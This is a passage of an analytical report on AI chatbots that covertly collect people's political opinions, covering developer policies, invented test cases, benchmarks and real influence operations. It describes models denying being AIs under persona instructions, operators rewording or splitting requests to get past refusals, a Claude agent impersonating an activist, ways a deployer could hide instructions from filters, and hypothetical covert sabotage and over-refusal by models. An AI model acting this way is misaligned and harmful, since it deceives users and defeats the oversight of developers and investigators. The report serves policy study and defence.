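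Excluding political conversations from the advertising system gives people real but limited protection. It would keep out a remark about immigration, but perhaps not remarks about buses, vegetables or a child's upbringing, which can also be evidence of someone's politics. Advertising to people interested in those subjects could reach one party's supporters more often than the other's, even if no one had recorded a political opinion.

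These companies still differ from the *Courier* in that they have published the purpose and have not said that their chatbots ask questions to learn what to advertise. If one of them told its chatbot to do that, a general statement about personalisation would disclose the purpose poorly. A user who knew that her chats might affect the advertisements she saw would still not know that the chatbot had asked about her weekend on an advertiser's behalf.

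## What should a model do when asked to run such a campaign?

A model should help people run open surveys. It should decline to collect political opinions from people who don't know it is collecting them, or to pose as people who don't exist. Some requests are harder to judge, mostly because a model usually can't verify who the requester is or what they will do with the answers. The large developers' published rules firmly prohibit fake personas, differ on political campaigns and barely cover surveys.

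### What the developers' rules cover

Developers publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a product, and customers who break it can lose access. A behaviour specification describes how the model should act in a conversation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such policies. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

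| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Allowed if honest | Banned, with some internal work allowed | Not mentioned |
| Fake personas | Banned by name | Banned as deceit or impersonation | Covered by a general ban on deception |
| Personal data | No collecting private information without permission | No profiling without authorisation, and no inferring of sensitive attributes | No use without legally required consent |
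| Telling people they face an AI | Required of consumer chatbots | No explicit duty | No explicit duty, but no false claims that a human wrote everything |
| Telling people they are being surveyed | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |

The companies disagree most about campaigning. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned promoting any candidate, party or position. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that this ban had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Its rules now focus on deception, and it counts writing campaign material as a legitimate request when it tests its models.

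OpenAI still has a much wider ban. Under its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, campaigns may use its models to summarise polls, analyse data or help write a speech that a person will give. Campaigns may not use them to mass-produce messages, decide which voter gets which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. The ban covers even chatbots that identify themselves and their sponsor. OpenAI wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

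OpenAI's rules on data also fit the *Courier* best. They forbid profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorisation, and the consultancy's choice of leaflet would break the rule on matching voters to messages. Anthropic's clause about building profiles covers only data combined from several sources, and the *Courier* has just one. The clause also applies only if the profile serves some other prohibited use. The *Courier* would more clearly break Anthropic's rules against soliciting private information without permission and tracking people by monitoring their communications. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, an older guidance page, also tells customers not to have agents build profiles from people's sensitive characteristics. Google's rule depends on where the user lives, because European law requires consent for recording political opinions and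 American law mostly doesn't.

None of the three policies explicitly requires a deployer to tell people that a chatbot is collecting their opinions, or why. A deployer can hardly get valid permission without telling them, but has to infer this from the rules on data. Anthropic explicitly requires only one notice, that the chatbot is an AI, and the *Courier* already gives it.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, the deployer's instructions, the user's, and finally default guidelines that context can override. The model should therefore obey the *Courier*'s owner over the resident unless a higher rule forbids it. The later revisions described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the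 model's own limits.

OpenAI gives deployers wide freedom partly because it expects users to switch to competitors if a deployer restricts them too much. That may work for a chatbot that refuses to talk about sport, since users notice the refusal. But the *Courier*'s users have never seen the instruction, so they can't leave in protest at it.

OpenAI also commits to never letting its models facilitate mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation. An early 2025 version of its Model Spec had a top-level rule against helping with targeted manipulation of political views, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A chatbot that only asks questions isn't clearly manipulating anyone's views, so the rule applies more clearly to the consultancy's leaflet than to the conversation about the pool. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the audit *SpecEval*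 (2025), GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules less well on political manipulation than on average.

Governments may get different terms from other customers. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI reviews intelligence and police uses case by case, though it rules out mass domestic surveillance. A government might therefore need the company's approval before it could use a model to question people covertly.

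### The facts that decide the answer

A model's response should depend on whether people know that an AI is surveying them, whether their answers are tied to them individually, who will hold the answers, and what the holder will do with them. The five invented requests below differ on these points.

| Request | What people know | Tied to individuals? | Who holds the answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
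| A campaign's open questionnaire | It is an AI and a survey | Only if they leave an address | The campaign | Writing a manifesto |
| A poll that names its sponsor at the end | It is an AI and a survey | No | A polling company | Totals for the sponsor |
| A shop assistant with political questions | It is an AI | Yes | The shop | Not stated |
| Fifty invented residents | Neither | Yes, by account name | An unnamed client | Not stated |
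| An ethics-approved study | It is an AI and a study, but not the real purpose | By code number | A university | Research |

Whether people know about the survey matters most, because those who don't can't refuse or guard their answers. The other facts determine how much harm they could suffer. Totals showing that the valley dislikes a new bypass are unlikely to hurt anyone who answered, but the same opinions stored by name could hurt someone whose employer wants the bypass built. Removing names isn't always enough, since a reply that mentions a street, a job and twin daughters may identify its author in a small valley.

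A model can rarely check who will hold the answers or how that party will use them. A consultancy can promise to use the data for research and then sell it a year later. So the model should rely less on promises and more on safeguards it can help build, such as a notice before the first question or a database with no column for names.

### A campaign's open questionnaire

A Green candidate for the Tarrow council wants a chatbot to ask visitors to the campaign's website ten questions. The opening message identifies the chatbot as an AI, names the campaign and explains that the answers will help write the manifesto. Visitors can leave an email address if they want a reply.

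The model should help and try to make the survey a good one. It should point out leading questions, such as whether people agree that the council has neglected the pool, because a candidate won't learn much from the answers. It should also suggest a separate box for permission to send campaign messages, since someone who gives an opinion about buses hasn't agreed to be contacted by the campaign.

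Anthropic's customers could run this chatbot, but OpenAI's could not. OpenAI's customers could still have the model summarise the replies to a paper questionnaire, and could probably have it draft the questions too, because neutral questions don't advocate anything.

OpenAI's caution is understandable because a campaign's questionnaire is also a way of finding supporters, and visitors may not realise how much a model can infer from what they write about buses and vegetables. The chatbot could also talk to thousands of voters who have never dealt with an AI interviewer. These are reasons to restrict what the campaign infers and whom it contacts afterwards, but banning the chatbot altogether mostly hurts candidates who can't afford human interviewers, since a national party can hire a call centre.

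### A poll that names its sponsor at the end

A polling company wants an AI to interview 1,000 voters about the bypass and tell them only afterwards that a construction firm paid for the poll, because naming the firm first could bias the answers. The model should help if the introduction makes clear that this is a poll and that the sponsor will be named at the end. As in any other poll, the interviewer must not name a false sponsor.

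Anthropic forbids hiding who sponsors material intended to influence opinion. This rule would cover a push poll disguised as research, but not a genuine poll. If the sponsor were a candidate, OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots would probably apply no matter how carefully the company ran the interviews.

Some voters would have refused to give their time to a construction firm, but they learn its name only after the interview. The interviewer can offer to delete their answers, although this brings back some of the bias that the late disclosure was meant to prevent. If 500 of the 1,000 voters support the bypass and 50 of the 500 opponents withdraw when they hear who paid, measured support rises from 50% to 500 ÷ 950, or 52.6%. That much bias seems acceptable for the sake of giving people a choice, and the company can report how many withdrew.

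People who leave the conversation early are a harder problem because they never learn the sponsor's name. The company should discard their answers unless it can tell them afterwards who the sponsor was.

### A shop assistant that slips in political questions

Suppose an online garden shop tells its assistant to bring up politics from time to time and log the replies under each customer's account. The model should keep helping customers choose products but decline to raise politics or log their views. If the shop asks for help planning this, the model can instead suggest an optional, clearly labelled survey, with the answers kept separate from customers' accounts.

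The shop's assistant may still need to ask questions that happen to relate to politics. A customer who says she wants an electric mower for environmental reasons reveals something about her values, but the assistant needs to know what kind of mower she wants, not how she votes. It can tell most legitimate questions from covert ones by checking whether the answer would help it serve the customer, though this can't stop the shop from later searching ordinary conversations for political clues.

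The model can openly ask customers whether they mind answering a few political questions, and tell them that the shop will save the replies with their account. The shop might object that customers already agreed to political questions when they opened their accounts, on a form the model can't see. This objection is serious, because deployers often know things that a model doesn't. But asking again takes only a few seconds for customers who have agreed, and it gives everyone else a choice. If the shop forbids the model to ask for permission, that is a good reason to doubt that customers gave it.

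The shop could also point out, correctly, that it already learns a great deal from what people buy, and some purchase records may reveal more than a remark about politics. But it can keep those records without misleading anyone about why its assistant is talking to them.

### Fifty invented residents

Suppose a client asks a model to invent fifty residents of the Tarrow Valley, with names, jobs and opinions, who will join local Facebook groups and ask people there about immigration. The model should refuse to create or run these accounts. The real residents would be misled about who was asking, why, and how many people wanted to know. Even if every question were neutral, fifty accounts raising immigration in the same month could persuade members of a small group that the whole valley was worried about it.

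Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have rules that cover this request. Anthropic prohibits fake personas and bots that claim to be human. OpenAI prohibits fake comments and other "astroturfed" activity, which is made to look like a grassroots movement. Google forbids impersonating "an individual (living or dead)", but an invented resident is neither, so Google would have to rely on its broader ban on deceptive actions.

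The model could offer to write the question for a single account that is open about who runs it. It could also create the fifty residents for a novelist, or for private use such as testing whether a draft questionnaire is confusing, because neither use would deceive a real person.

The client might reply that people speak more frankly to neighbours than to pollsters, and that journalists sometimes go undercover because nobody would answer them otherwise. The client might indeed learn very little from a hostile group by using an openly labelled account. But an undercover journalist has an editor and can decide to stop when someone becomes upset. If one of the invented residents caused harm, the neighbours wouldn't know whom to complain to.

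### A study with ethics approval

A university researcher wants to measure how much a chatbot can learn about people's politics when they think the study is about customer service. The participants will have agreed to join a study, an ethics board has approved the plan, and the researcher will explain the deception right after the chat. Zhan and colleagues' experiment on personal information worked in much the same way.

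The model should help. It can ask how participants will give consent, what the debriefing will cover and when the data will be deleted. A real researcher should already have worked these out. It can also make the program show the debriefing automatically, so participants see it even if the researcher forgets. Google may make exceptions for scientific work, and OpenAI may approve particular partners. Anthropic's usage policy has no general exception for research, but its privacy rules depend largely on whether people have given permission.

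Anybody can claim ethics approval, and a model could write a convincing approval letter. Real approval isn't enough either, since the board in Zurich approved an experiment on Reddit users who had never agreed to be in one. The model should give more weight to the participants' situation than to the approval. If they know they are in a study and will learn the truth the same day, a false claim of approval does limited harm. If the researcher wants to question strangers on a public forum, the model should decline even if the approval is genuine.

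This rule would prevent some useful research, including studies of whether people notice an undisclosed AI. Researchers could still do such work with models they run themselves, but only their ethics boards would then protect the people they study.

### A chatbot already running under hidden instructions

In four of the five cases, the model can discuss the plan with the person who wants it, though the shop's assistant can't once it is serving customers. The *Courier*'s chatbot can't because the owner wrote its instructions earlier and only the resident is present.

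If a user asks whether the model is an AI, it should say yes, whatever name or personality the owner has given it. The only reasonable exception is a story the user has set up herself, in which she wants a character to stay in role, because she already knows the truth.

The question "Why do you want to know?" is harder to answer. The chatbot would be lying if it said that it wanted to help her better or was just curious. It could tell her that it has been instructed to learn her views and save them. Or it could say that it can't discuss its instructions, that she doesn't have to answer, and that the site may keep what she writes. The last reply keeps the owner's instructions confidential and still gives her enough information to protect herself. The full explanation is better, particularly if she has already answered questions without knowing about the log, because she couldn't tell from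 a vague remark about storage that her answers had gone into a political profile.

Deployers have good reasons for keeping most instructions confidential. A shop may not want competitors to copy its prompt, and a maths tutor told not to give away the answer would be less useful if students could read that instruction and get round it. OpenAI recognises that users may not know these instructions exist and may have different goals from the deployer. The model can refuse to reveal its instructions without claiming that it has none. But it shouldn't give a false reason for asking a question, even to keep its instructions confidential, and if it can't ask the question without giving a false reason, it shouldn't ask it.

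It is more debatable whether the chatbot should warn the resident before she asks. She can't ask about a log she has no reason to suspect, and the chatbot may be the only one in the conversation with any information about it. But the chatbot may have misinterpreted its instruction, which could be part of a test, or users might have agreed to the logging on a page the model can't see. OpenAI points out that a model sometimes can't tell whether there is a user separate from the developer.

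False warnings could easily outnumber correct ones. As an invented example, suppose 100 of a million deployed chatbots have instructions to collect opinions covertly, and a model recognises 95% of these but also wrongly suspects 0.1% of the others. It would then warn users of 95 covert chatbots and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one warning in ten would be justified. If each warning accused the deployer of spying, the model would do a lot of damage to honest businesses.

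A milder warning avoids most of this damage. When the resident starts writing about her politics, the chatbot can mention that the site may store the conversation and that she needn't share anything personal. The same is true of most websites, so the warning does little harm to an honest deployer. The model should be more direct when the danger is greater, for example if its instructions show that the deployer wants to identify critics of a government and a user is about to name one.

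Reporting the deployer to the police or a newspaper would be a much bigger step. OpenAI forbids its models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. The company monitors for misuse itself and has people review a case before referring it to the police. This division of work seems sensible because investigators can look at an account's other activity, while the model usually sees only one conversation. Telling a user why the chatbot asked her a question isn't whistleblowing in this sense, because she is part of the conversation and the answer concerns her own data.

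The chatbot could also pretend to obey, asking clumsy questions or filling the log with nonsense. This might seem a good way to frustrate a dishonest owner, who would waste time on useless data and might not think to switch models. An owner who sees an open refusal knows to try again with different wording, and Zhan and colleagues got round the refusals they met.

But false log entries would describe real people. If the chatbot recorded made-up opinions for the resident, the consultancy might treat her as an opponent of immigration because of something she never said. A model that misjudged an honest pollster would ruin the survey without anyone finding out. Developers would struggle to correct such mistakes because secret sabotage looks like ordinary incompetence. And if a model sometimes sabotages work it disapproves of, nobody can fully rely on it for anything else.

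The model should therefore make its refusal visible. OpenAI tells its models to say explicitly when they can't fulfil an instruction and to follow the remaining ones. In the *Courier*'s case, the chatbot would answer the question about the pool and leave out the political questions. If its software required an entry for political views, it would write that it had not collected any. The resident doesn't need a lecture, but the owner should be able to see from the log what the model declined to do.

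A refusal like this gives her only partial protection. The site still has the transcript, and the consultancy can run other software on it.

### The case for and against refusing

The main argument for refusing is that the people being questioned have no say in the request. A user who asks for bad advice takes most of the risk, but here the consultancy and the site's owner make the plan and the resident would bear the risk. Refusing also restores a limit that the need for staff used to place on covert work. Someone who wanted to question 10,000 people under false pretences once had to recruit interviewers, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist, whereas a model that always complies removes that obstacle.

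Broad refusal mainly burdens people with honest purposes. A model that avoided anything involving politics and personal data would turn away pollsters, students of public opinion and candidates for the parish council, as Anthropic found with its earlier ban on campaign material. Well-funded organisations can hire people to do the work. Dishonest ones can download a model and run it themselves, so refusal may delay them by only a few days.

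OpenAI argued in March 2026 that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. This is a good argument against refusing to help one party because the model or its developer prefers another. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that models must not deceive users, because such a rule treats every party alike and lets the person being questioned decide whether to take part.

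These arguments support a narrow refusal, in which the model declines to secretly collect people's political views or run fake personas but still helps with open surveys. It would sometimes be deceived, since a liar can describe a covert survey as an open one. The model can make that lie less useful by asking for a notice and a debriefing for participants and building them into the software, though a determined deployer can remove them later.

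People can also easily avoid a narrow rule by splitting the work into separate requests. Someone could ask for ten friendly questions about council services, then for code that saves chat messages under a customer number, then for a program that sorts comments by political outlook. A museum, a shop and a political scientist might each have a good reason to ask for one of these. The covert purpose is visible only when the requests are considered together, and the model may not see them together if the person starts a new chat for each one.

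Real operations have mixed tasks in this way, although not necessarily to avoid refusals. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign, but that the same user also asked it to edit status reports. Editing a report is harmless in most contexts, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use in an office.

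If a user has explained that customers mustn't find out about the political questions, the model should take that into account when the user asks for the database code later in the same conversation. Across separate conversations, the company that provides the model is better able to notice the pattern, because it can compare requests from the same account. But this means monitoring what users write, including many who have done nothing wrong, and it fails if someone gets the questions from one company's model and the code from another's.

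## What do models and their developers do in practice?

Models differ widely in whether they will help with political deception, and a deployer's instructions can change a model's behavior. In a test of 17 models published in July 2026, the share of doubtful claims from state-linked media that a model promoted ranged from 9% to 91%. Developers also look for people running deceptive campaigns by studying what an account does over time, which catches some campaigns whose individual requests look harmless. Someone who is refused or banned can often switch to another model.

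### Requests for political deception

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives results for 600 requests about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material, so a model that refused everything would have scored 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 100% of the requests appropriately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%.

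Both models did less well in longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. These rates are high for a single attempt, but an operator can try repeatedly. If each attempt with Opus 4.7 had an independent 6% chance of getting an inappropriate response, an operator making 20 attempts would have a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of getting at least one. However, one inappropriate response falls far short of a working campaign, and repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice.

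Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without a human prompting each step. With the usual training and safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another new model, completed more than half the tasks, and they would still have needed substantial human direction. Refusals therefore matter more now that some models can complete most of the tasks.

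Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) that Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new set of election conversations. Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. The *Courier*'s owner would use the programming interface and write the instructions, so the claude.ai results would probably overstate how well the residents' version of the model handles such requests. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests of tracking and surveillance and judged the model's overall performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6's.

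Anthropic chose these tests and applied them to its own models. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) put the same requests to 17 models from eight companies. Each week, the researchers' monitoring system gathers claims from media and officials linked to Russia, China and Iran, and selects 50 that would do harm if many people believed them. It then asks each model to write a post supporting each claim, using four wordings that range from a plain request to one that asks the model to play a news influencer or campaigner. Another model judges whether the response repeats the claim, strengthens it or makes it harmless. The scores exclude claims that an automated fact-check found to be true. The researchers work for the company that runs the monitoring system.

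| Model | Promoted claims from state-linked sources | Promoted uncontroversial political facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 96% |

The last column shows a downside of some of the caution. Haiku often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts, and the judge counted this as weakening the posts. Part of its low score therefore comes from caution about political posts in general. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in 35% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. Ministral 14B strengthened the claim in 62% of cases, adding details that were not in the original.

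None of the requests included the claim's source or a warning that it might be false. A model that complied may have treated the user as an ordinary person with a strong opinion, so the benchmark is a poor measure of willingness to deceive on purpose. It better measures what an operator could get from a model, since operators rarely reveal who they are. The plainest wording also got the most compliance, so operators may not need a cover story.

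*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) also tested plainly worded requests, in this case for surveillance tasks such as profiling individuals and writing monitoring software. Between March and May 2026, the public ChatGPT website gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests (60%). Some replies stated a refusal and then supplied the instructions anyway, so counting refusals by their opening words would make the model look safer than it was. The 60% rate applies only to these 55 requests. Hussain chose them to explore what ChatGPT might produce, and some could have had innocent uses.

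These tests mostly concern writing posts or building surveillance tools, so they are indirect evidence about the *Courier*. The closest test of covert questioning is still Zhan and colleagues' trial, in which the researchers bypassed every model's refusal.

### Admitting to being an AI

Someone talking to a persona account may ask whether it is a bot. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how six text models answer that question. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, combined 20 versions of the question with 35 sets of instructions and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 exchanges per model.

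When the instructions only described a helpful assistant, most of the models almost always admitted to being an AI. When the instructions gave them a human persona, with little more than a name, a sex and an age, most admitted it less than half the time. When the instructions also forbade them to admit it, all six did so less than 1.5% of the time. The researchers then added a line telling the models always to disclose when asked, but the rate stayed below 25%.

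The six models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and newer models might be more truthful. Each exchange was a single question in English, and a person who pressed the point might get a different answer. The result is still a serious problem for rules that rely on the model to identify itself, because a deployer who wants to hide the AI also writes its instructions.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, used a less direct question, asking sixteen freely downloadable models how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. Under neutral instructions, the models mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When the instructions gave them a human career, the rate fell to 36.2% on average. It was 60% for a financial adviser and 24% for a neurosurgeon, and some models in the neurosurgeon role described going to medical school. Individual models'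 averages with human careers ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and larger models did not reliably disclose more often than smaller ones.

Instructing the neurosurgeon persona to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and describing the persona as a role-play lowered it to 12.4%. An honest deployer who wants a chatbot with a human name can therefore make it much more truthful by adding one sentence, although a few models barely responded to that instruction and a dishonest deployer can leave it out.

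Neither experiment tested whether a model would admit to keeping a log or explain why it had asked a question. The *Courier*'s users already know that they are talking to an AI, so those answers would be more useful to them than being told that it is one.

### The refused operation against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Japan's future prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, the user proposed posting and amplifying negative comments about her, sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, and stirring up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped.

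At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the plan's six themes, omitting Inner Mongolia. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* says the group probably used a different model, since the group's reports mentioned DeepSeek and other Chinese systems. The group may not have needed a model for the planning, because the user had already written down the main ideas before coming to ChatGPT.

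The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning and delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The campaign then did very badly. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The refusal should not get credit for this because, according to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and the unit's other work did little better. The unit claimed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments.

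The user's return probably helped investigators more than the refusal helped Takaichi. If the user had not come back after the refusal, OpenAI would have known about a plan but not that anyone had carried it out.

### Operators who reword their requests

Other operators change their requests when the model objects and keep using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform profiled voters by constituency and managed about 1,000 fake accounts. When Claude identified one document as political defamation, the operator settled on milder wording and continued building the platform. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused a Russian operator's request to name real people as militants, and the operator attributed the material to anonymous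 sources instead.

A model that refuses some requests can still give a user most of what they need. A user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese government interests wanted to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. But it drafted approaches in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The user spoke no Arabic and could hardly have held the conversations without Claude's help.

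In an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, the operators used a Claude-based agent to impersonate a real activist. They had it study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told it that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who were unaware of this as far as Anthropic knows. The operators then analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

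This is the closest known political case to the *Courier*. A model talked to people under a false identity, and someone turned their messages into stored profiles. The operation was much smaller than a campaign aimed at a whole population. Anthropic does not report whether the agent asked people for their opinions or mostly let them talk. The people profiled were in far more danger than the *Courier*'s readers, because an Iranian who corresponds with an exiled opposition group could be arrested if the profiles leaked.

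### Judging an account instead of a request

Drafting an invitation to a paid consultation and translating a friendly message are ordinary office tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that some requests in "Silver Lining Playbook", the operation behind the Nimbus Hub emails, looked like plausible recruitment or routine software installation. The combination of details gave the users away. They claimed to work in Hong Kong but wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, kept mainland office hours and hid their location with VPNs. They also asked how US federal staff were distributed across the states.

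Each detail has an innocent explanation. A Hong Kong firm may well employ people on the mainland, and many people there use VPNs to reach blocked websites. If a developer banned accounts based only on language and working hours, most of the people banned would be Chinese office workers.

Matches with public posts are much stronger evidence. In a Russian case that OpenAI named "Fish Food", one prompt produced a batch of seven posts, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. Six apparently separate people are unlikely to have an honest reason for publishing text from the same batch. The match also helped to show why some posts spread. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, probably because the accounts had different numbers of followers.

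Repetition can reveal an operation too. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account, which used the same rigid format for every article. On one day, the sites published nearly identical stories within three minutes of each other. One operator in Bangladesh split fake news production across 29 Claude accounts, so a system that checked each account separately would have detected only a fraction of the work.

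Some discoveries depended on tips from other companies. OpenAI found a Russian operation aimed at Africa after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found one in Kenya after OpenAI reported people returning to its own service. A company that sees only an operation's translations may have no reason to worry until another company describes the fake accounts.

Nobody can calculate what share of operations these methods catch, because the ones they miss are unknown. Detection can also be slow. The network of 70 sites had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic described it, though few people had read them. A covert interviewer could do harm in far fewer messages, since a person may reveal their politics in one conversation.

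Private questions also leave no public posts to match. But if the *Courier* used a hosted model, it would send its system prompt to the developer with every conversation, and an automated filter could detect an instruction to learn and record people's views on immigration. The owner could avoid this by telling the chatbot only to be curious about its readers and using separate software to extract their opinions later, so that the developer would see what looked like a chatty local news assistant.

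### Review, audits and limits on data

A platform that hosts other people's chatbots can read each chatbot's instructions before publishing it, so its reviewers are better placed than any user to detect covert profiling. They can also compare the data a chatbot sends to an outside server with what it needs for its stated job. But Wu and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's Actions showed that a chatbot's being listed on a platform is weak evidence that its data practices are clear. Reviewers also can't see what happens on the outside server, and the deployer can change what the server does after the chatbot is approved.

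Auditors can pose as ordinary users and record what a chatbot asks. This can take patience. If the *Courier*'s chatbot asked political questions at random in 3.4% of conversations, as often as Velez and colleagues' hidden persuader raised basic income, an auditor would need 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.966⁸⁷ ≈ 95%

If the chatbot asked for opinions in only 0.3% of conversations, an auditor would need about 1,000 conversations to be likely to see it happen. Auditors can shorten the work by bringing up council taxes or housing to see whether the chatbot pursues the subject. They would still see only the questions, which a friendly assistant might ask anyway. In the EU, an auditor who used a real account could request their stored data and compare it with the conversation. A deployer that lied in its reply would take a much greater legal risk than one that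 only asked nosy questions.

Limits on memory and logging reduce what an owner, a hacker or a later buyer can learn from old conversations. They only help against the *Courier* if they apply to the deployer, because its owner keeps a copy of every chat no matter what the model's developer deletes. Strict limits on the developer also hinder investigators, who need old conversations to connect 29 accounts or compare a draft with a public post. As a compromise, the company could keep records briefly for security staff and bar their use for advertising or profiling, though users would have to trust it to follow that rule.

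Developers can also decline to serve the buyers of political profiles. OpenAI chose not to accept political advertisements before the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. This keeps campaigns from paying to reach voters inside ChatGPT, but it doesn't affect a consultancy that prints leaflets.

### Labels and advice to users

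Labels help people who would not think to ask whether they are talking to a machine. Drawing on earlier research, Gausen and colleagues note that deployers can leave labels off, users stop noticing them, and a telephone call has no screen to show one. Their own experiment tested only how models respond when asked whether they are machines.

Labelling automated accounts on social media is harder, because an operator who invents a person will not disclose that the account is automated, so the social network has to detect it. The Malaysian platform in Anthropic's report was built to evade detection. It gave new accounts a period of ordinary-looking activity before using them and regularly changed their internet addresses.

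Asking an account whether it is an AI is sensible, but only an admission is informative. Suppose 10% of the accounts that send someone political questions are models instructed to hide that they are AIs, and the rest are people, who all truthfully say they are human. An admission would then settle the matter. But based on Gausen and colleagues' results, at least 98.5% of the models would not admit to being an AI, so without an admission the person should still put the chance that the account is a model at about 9.9%.

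People can also watch for questions unrelated to what they asked. This would have helped against the blunter chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial, but hardly against the sympathetic one. The *Courier*'s question about the pool would not stand out either. It is safest to assume that whoever runs the chatbot can keep and analyse anything typed into it. But people who strictly followed that advice would give up some useful help, particularly with health or family problems, so advice to users can't replace limits on deployers.

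### When the model runs on the operator's own machines

An operator who downloads a model avoids account bans, the developer's filters and investigators reading the conversations. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the operator can reword them indefinitely or retrain the model to comply. Many requests work without either step. In Quelle and colleagues' benchmark, Ministral 3B, a downloadable model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, promoted 88% of the claims from state-linked sources.

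Operators have nevertheless kept using hosted models even when they had alternatives. The Chinese police user described experiments with local models but still brought the plan and the status reports to ChatGPT. Hosted models may be better or more convenient, and some operators are careless. As long as operators keep using hosted models, developers will keep catching people who could have avoided detection by using local ones.

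Other defences don't depend on the model's developer. A social media platform can remove fake accounts no matter where their text was written, and outside investigators can connect websites through shared hosting or registration dates. Neither would see much of what a *Courier* did if it ran a downloaded model on its own website. Exposing its log would probably take an auditor, a legal demand for the data or an employee willing to talk.
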